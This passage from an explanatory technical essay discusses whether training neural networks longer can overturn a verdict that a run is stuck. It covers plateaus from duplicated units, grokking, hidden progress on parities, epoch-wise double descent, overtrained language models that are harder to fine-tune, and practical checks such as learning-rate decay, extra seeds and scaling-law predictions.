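| Show that the minimum is bad | Other weights give a loss of 0.382 instead of 0.578 | Find weights with a much lower loss, usually by training again |

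## Whether longer training changes the verdict

Nobody can train a large network long enough for theory to guarantee a small gradient, but engineers can often continue a stopped run for a while. Some runs then improve a great deal, as the C-Loss networks of Apicella and colleagues did after the point where a patience rule would have stopped them.

In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) warned that validation error can stay flat for a long time before dropping steeply. They advised engineers to train until the network is clearly overfitting and then keep the best weights from the run. This is safer than stopping at the first rise in validation error, but a network on a plateau may never overfit, and one that is clearly overfitting may still improve later.

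### Plateaus from duplicated units

A long flat stretch in the loss can arise when two hidden units compute the same function. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) explains how this happens in networks with one hidden layer.

Suppose a network is at a critical point and one of its units contributes v · φ(ux) to the output, where φ is the activation function. If we replace this unit with two copies that have the same input weight u and output weights λv and (1 − λ)v, their combined contribution equals the original unit's, so the predictions and the loss are the same for every value of λ. The gradient also remains zero, because each copy's gradient is a multiple of the original unit's. The critical point of the smaller network therefore corresponds to a line of critical points in the larger one.

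To leave the line, the copies have to become different. If their input weights move a small distance δ apart while the average weighted by λ and 1 − λ stays at u, the loss changes by about:

½ · λ(1 − λ) · A · δ²

A depends on the data and on the smaller network's errors. In one of Fukumizu and Amari's examples, A was 1.91. At λ = 0.5, separating the copies therefore raises the loss by 0.24δ², and the point is a local minimum. At λ = 1.5, separating them lowers the loss by 0.72δ², and the point is a saddle. The network computes the same function at both points. With several inputs, A is a matrix, and if it has both positive and negative eigenvalues, every point on the line is a saddle.

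The local minimum in this example is bad because two units could have fitted the data almost exactly, but the copies do no better than a single unit. Fukumizu and Amari evaluated the loss at a million random points close to the minimum, and it was higher at all of them.

Training can still escape these minima because the loss is level along the line, so gradient noise pushes λ back and forth until it leaves the range between 0 and 1. The copies can then separate. Fukumizu and Amari simulated this with three tanh units and 100 examples, starting the network close to one of these minima and updating the weights after each example. The training error hardly changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped steeply.

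An engineer who stopped that run at pass 10,000 would have seen a flat loss and a tiny gradient. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalue on this part of the line, so checking it would not have helped. The weights were near a true local minimum, and exact gradient descent could have stayed there forever. Whether to call this a bad minimum or a plateau depends on the noise and on how long the run continues. Maleknia and Sato's networks, which crossed a plateau before overfitting, were of the same kind.

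In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues found that 10 to 30 percent of random starts ended on such a line in small networks without biases. Adding biases removed almost all of these traps. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) extends the construction to deep networks.

Martinelli and colleagues also found a slower structure, which they call a channel to infinity, in networks with biases and ordinary starting weights. The input weights of two units become nearly equal, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. With one input, the pair computes something like this, plus an ordinary unit:

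[φ((w + ε)x) − φ((w − ε)x)] / (2ε)

As ε shrinks, this approaches x · φ′(wx), which usually neither unit could compute alone. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the network appears to be at a flat minimum. Networks in channels had about the same losses as networks at ordinary minima, so ending up in a channel was not a particular disadvantage.

### Sudden late generalization

The training loss stalls in those examples, whereas in grokking the network fits its training data early and starts to predict new data correctly only much later.

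In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on equations such as a ÷ b = c in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They used half of the 9,312 possible equations for training and the rest for validation. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy improved very little before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The validation loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, so any ordinary patience rule would have ended the run long before the network generalized.

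This network's training loss was already close to zero, so it was never in a bad minimum. Concluding that it could only memorize would have been the mistake.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the change from memorizing to generalizing is less sudden inside the network. A small transformer learning addition modulo 113 memorized its training examples in about 1,400 epochs, then gradually built a general method based on sines and cosines. Validation accuracy jumped only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers.

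Weight decay is not always necessary for generalization. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced some failures to generalize to rounding errors that appear when a classifier that already fits every example keeps making its scores larger. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−17) rounds to exactly 1, so if the correct answer's score exceeds the only alternative's by 17, the computed loss for that example is zero and the correct answer's score receives no gradient. When Prieto and colleagues changed the calculation to avoid these errors, networks generalized without weight decay. A computed gradient of exactly zero can therefore be a rounding error, even when the network is not near a critical point.

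Most work on grokking uses small networks and artificial tasks. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for it in checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They found that the model memorized different groups of data at different times and generalized from them later. Because these delays don't coincide, the model's average performance may not jump suddenly.

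### Hidden progress on parities

A network can make progress that doesn't show in the loss, even when every batch contains new examples and memorization is therefore not a factor. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compute the parity of k unknown bits out of n. In one of their main settings, the networks had to find the 3 relevant bits among 50, a choice from 19,600 combinations. The loss stayed near the level of guessing for a long time and then fell abruptly.

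Barak and colleagues showed that SGD had been making steady progress toward finding the right bits rather than searching for them at random. While the loss was flat, the weights on the relevant bits were slowly growing. Tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training revealed this growth.

Suppose each of 51 bits is coded as 1 or −1, the label is the product of four of them, and a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₁). On average, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is about 16 times as large for a weight on one of those four bits as for any other weight. This signal is present from the first step, but it is only about 0.001 in size, while the gradient from a single example varies by about 0.7. Averaging over roughly 380,000 examples reduces the noise in one weight's gradient to the size of the signal.

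Furman and colleagues attribute the difficulty of learning parities to very flat saddles, which fits the long wait before the loss fell. But an engineer could not have predicted that fall from a growing weight, because noise also moves weights. Barak and colleagues could interpret the movement because they knew which bits mattered.

### Validation error that falls twice

Validation error can also fall again after a clear rise. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs after giving 20 percent of the training images wrong labels. In the widest networks, test error fell, rose as the networks came close to fitting all the labels, and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. In medium-sized networks, test error rose and did not recover, so stopping early was best. In the smallest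 networks, test error kept falling.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, attribute the second fall in error to the network learning different features at different speeds. Each feature has its own best stopping time, so the sum of the features' errors can dip twice.

The least-squares formula from the first view can produce the same shape. Suppose we have 1,000 examples with noise of variance 10 and a learning rate of 0.5. Each of 400 fast directions has curvature 1 and true position 0.1, and one slow direction has curvature 0.01 and true position 3.

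| Step | Error in fast directions | Error in slow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| 21 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| 459 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

After the first step, the fast directions mostly fit noise and the total error rises, until the slow direction gradually brings it down. The error doesn't fall below its step 1 value until step 27, but a patience of 20 steps would end the run at step 21 and keep the weights from step 1. The training loss has a single minimum and falls at every step, so the run was not stuck in a bad minimum.

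Nakkiran and colleagues saw the strongest effects with wrong labels, and longer training may not bring a second fall in test error in any particular network. The 2026 results of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also varied with the network's depth.

### Language models beyond the compute-optimal point

Developers of language models usually stop at a token budget chosen in advance. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated that the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Many developers now use far more tokens per weight, because a small model costs less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight.

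Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final loss of many runs with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted loss is E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. A, B, α and β are positive numbers fitted to the runs. Suppose E is 1.80, A/N^α is 0.35, and B/D^β is 0.40 at 20 tokens per weight, with β = 0.3. The loss is then 2.55. Ten times as many tokens would lower it to 2.35 and a hundred times as many to 2.25, still above the 2.15 that this model would approach in the limit. A compute-optimal run like this one ends well before its model has stopped learning, because a larger model would make better use of additional computation.

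*EvoLM* (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights on up to 320 billion tokens, and performance improved much more slowly beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per weight.

Even so, very long training can be worthwhile. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models given the same computation for answering, so smaller models got more attempts at each question. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million weights succeeded at least once on 49.9 percent of questions. The best compute-optimal model, with 455 million weights, did so on 27.3 percent. The small model had roughly 27 attempts and the large one about two, so the comparison supports repeated attempts with a small model more than it supports long training itself.

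Developers who run out of new text can repeat what they have. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training for up to four epochs on the same text was almost as good as training on the same amount of new text. In the paper's fitted formula, four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of new text, and forty are worth only about 15. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that models eventually overfit repeated text under standard settings, and that the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. So when more epochs stop helping, the cause may be the settings rather than the amount of text.

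### Are overtrained models harder to fine-tune?

Developers rarely use a pretrained language model without first fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, reported that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of training. After instruction tuning, though, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. It also did worse on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers did not see the effect in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion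 tokens.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning does more damage to a model that has trained for longer. Near a point with a small gradient, moving the weights raises the pretraining loss by about half the squared distance times the curvature in that direction. Suppose longer training lowers the loss from 2.60 to 2.57 but doubles the relevant curvature. If fine-tuning raised the loss of the model with less training by 0.05, the same movement would raise the longer-trained model's loss by 0.10. The longer-trained model would then end at 2.67 and the other at 2.65.

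The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints had trained on more tokens and at a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate matters more than the number of tokens. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose quickly once the rate fell. The damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same time. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

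The number of tokens probably matters too. Springer and colleagues also trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Models trained on more tokens still lost more performance when fine-tuned in the same way. Choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model prevented the decline on some tasks but not on others.

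*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) suggests that keeping the learning rate constant until the end of pretraining can reduce the problem. An 8-billion-weight model trained this way had a pretraining loss 0.127 higher than the best of the models trained with a falling learning rate, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher than the best of them. The gain was 0.7 points for a 1-billion-weight model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

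Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used an optimizer that favors flatter regions. With it, fine-tuning a model with 60 million weights on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5. They also compared different lengths for the period at the end of training when the learning rate falls. Lowering the rate over the last 20 percent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over the last 5 percent, the shortest period they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning.

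The benefits of a longer run sometimes outweighed the harm from overtraining. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, the small overtrained models kept their lead after fine-tuning, although the best amount of overtraining was then somewhat lower.

These results support the first view, because the model with the lowest training loss was not always the most useful. They don't show that any run was stuck. The base models kept improving with more tokens, and the extra damage appeared only after someone changed the weights.

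### Checks that can replace convergence

An engineer who cannot train a model to convergence can still test specific explanations for a disappointing loss. The table lists five checks, with one error each can reveal and one it can miss.

| Check | Mistaken verdict it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A longer run | A plateau is a minimum | A drop that comes after the extension ends |
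| A learning-rate decay | The loss has stopped at its lowest level, when noise or overshooting keeps it up | A lower valley elsewhere |
| Several random seeds | One unlucky start shows what the network can do | A shortfall in every run |
| A wider network | The data allow no lower loss | Whether the original network could have done better |
| A loss predicted from smaller runs | An unusually high loss is normal for a model of this size | A shortfall that the smaller runs share |

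No single extension is long enough for every case. Someone who stopped at pass 10,000 of Fukumizu and Amari's plateau would have had to more than double the run, and grokking took about a thousand times as long as memorization. If the schedule ended at a learning rate of zero, the engineer also has to raise the rate again or continue from an earlier checkpoint. A drop in the loss during the extension shows that the earlier flat stretch was not the end, but a loss that stays flat is only weak evidence that training has nothing more to gain.

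**Decaying the learning rate** usually takes much less computation than a long extension, because the engineer can start from a recent checkpoint. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-weight model's loss was about 0.11 lower when the learning rate fell to zero near the end than when it stayed constant. The constant-rate run might have looked stuck to someone comparing it with runs that had finished their decay. But a decay probably just takes the weights deeper into their current valley, so the loss can level off again at a value that is still too high.

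Training with several random seeds helps when only some starting weights lead to failure. On the flattened XOR task of Świrszcz and colleagues, gradient descent with seven ReLUs failed in 14 percent of runs, so the chance that three independent runs all fail is about 0.3 percent. But the runs share their data, architecture, optimizer, budget and method of drawing starting weights, and any of these can cause the same problem in every run. More seeds would not have helped the transformer of Makkuva and colleagues, for example, because small random weights led it to the bad minimum. Runs can also give the same result because they all stopped too soon. After 1,000 steps, grokking runs could all have shown perfect training accuracy and poor validation accuracy.

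If a wider network reaches a much lower loss on the same data, the data were not the limit. The original network may still have done as well as it could, because the wider one has more weights. Copying a unit in the stuck network is a more targeted test, since the loss at first stays the same. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, copying a unit at an ordinary local minimum creates a line or higher-dimensional flat region that contains saddles, except in degenerate cases. With suitable output weights for the copies, training can then find a way to a lower loss. This helps the engineer get a better model, but that way down may not have existed in the original network.

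Engineers can fit a formula to small runs and check whether a larger one reaches the loss the formula predicts. According to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the company predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. A run whose loss is well above the prediction deserves investigation, although the formula may also be wrong. When Roberts and colleagues used ordinary runs to predict the performance of heavily overtrained models, their two methods were off by 2.8 and 8.4 percent, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

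A run that matches the loss predicted from smaller runs may still have fallen short of what its network could reach, because the smaller runs may have fallen short too. If every run ends 0.10 above the loss its network could have reached, the fitted constant E will be 0.10 too high, and every run will still lie exactly on the curve. If the shortfall shrinks as models grow, the fit can absorb it into the model-size term, A/N^α, instead. More runs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

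To find a shortfall that all the runs share, the engineer has to change something they have in common, as Dewulf and colleagues did when they replaced Muon with Aurora. A curve fitted only to models trained with Muon could have predicted the next Muon run accurately without showing that a better result was possible.
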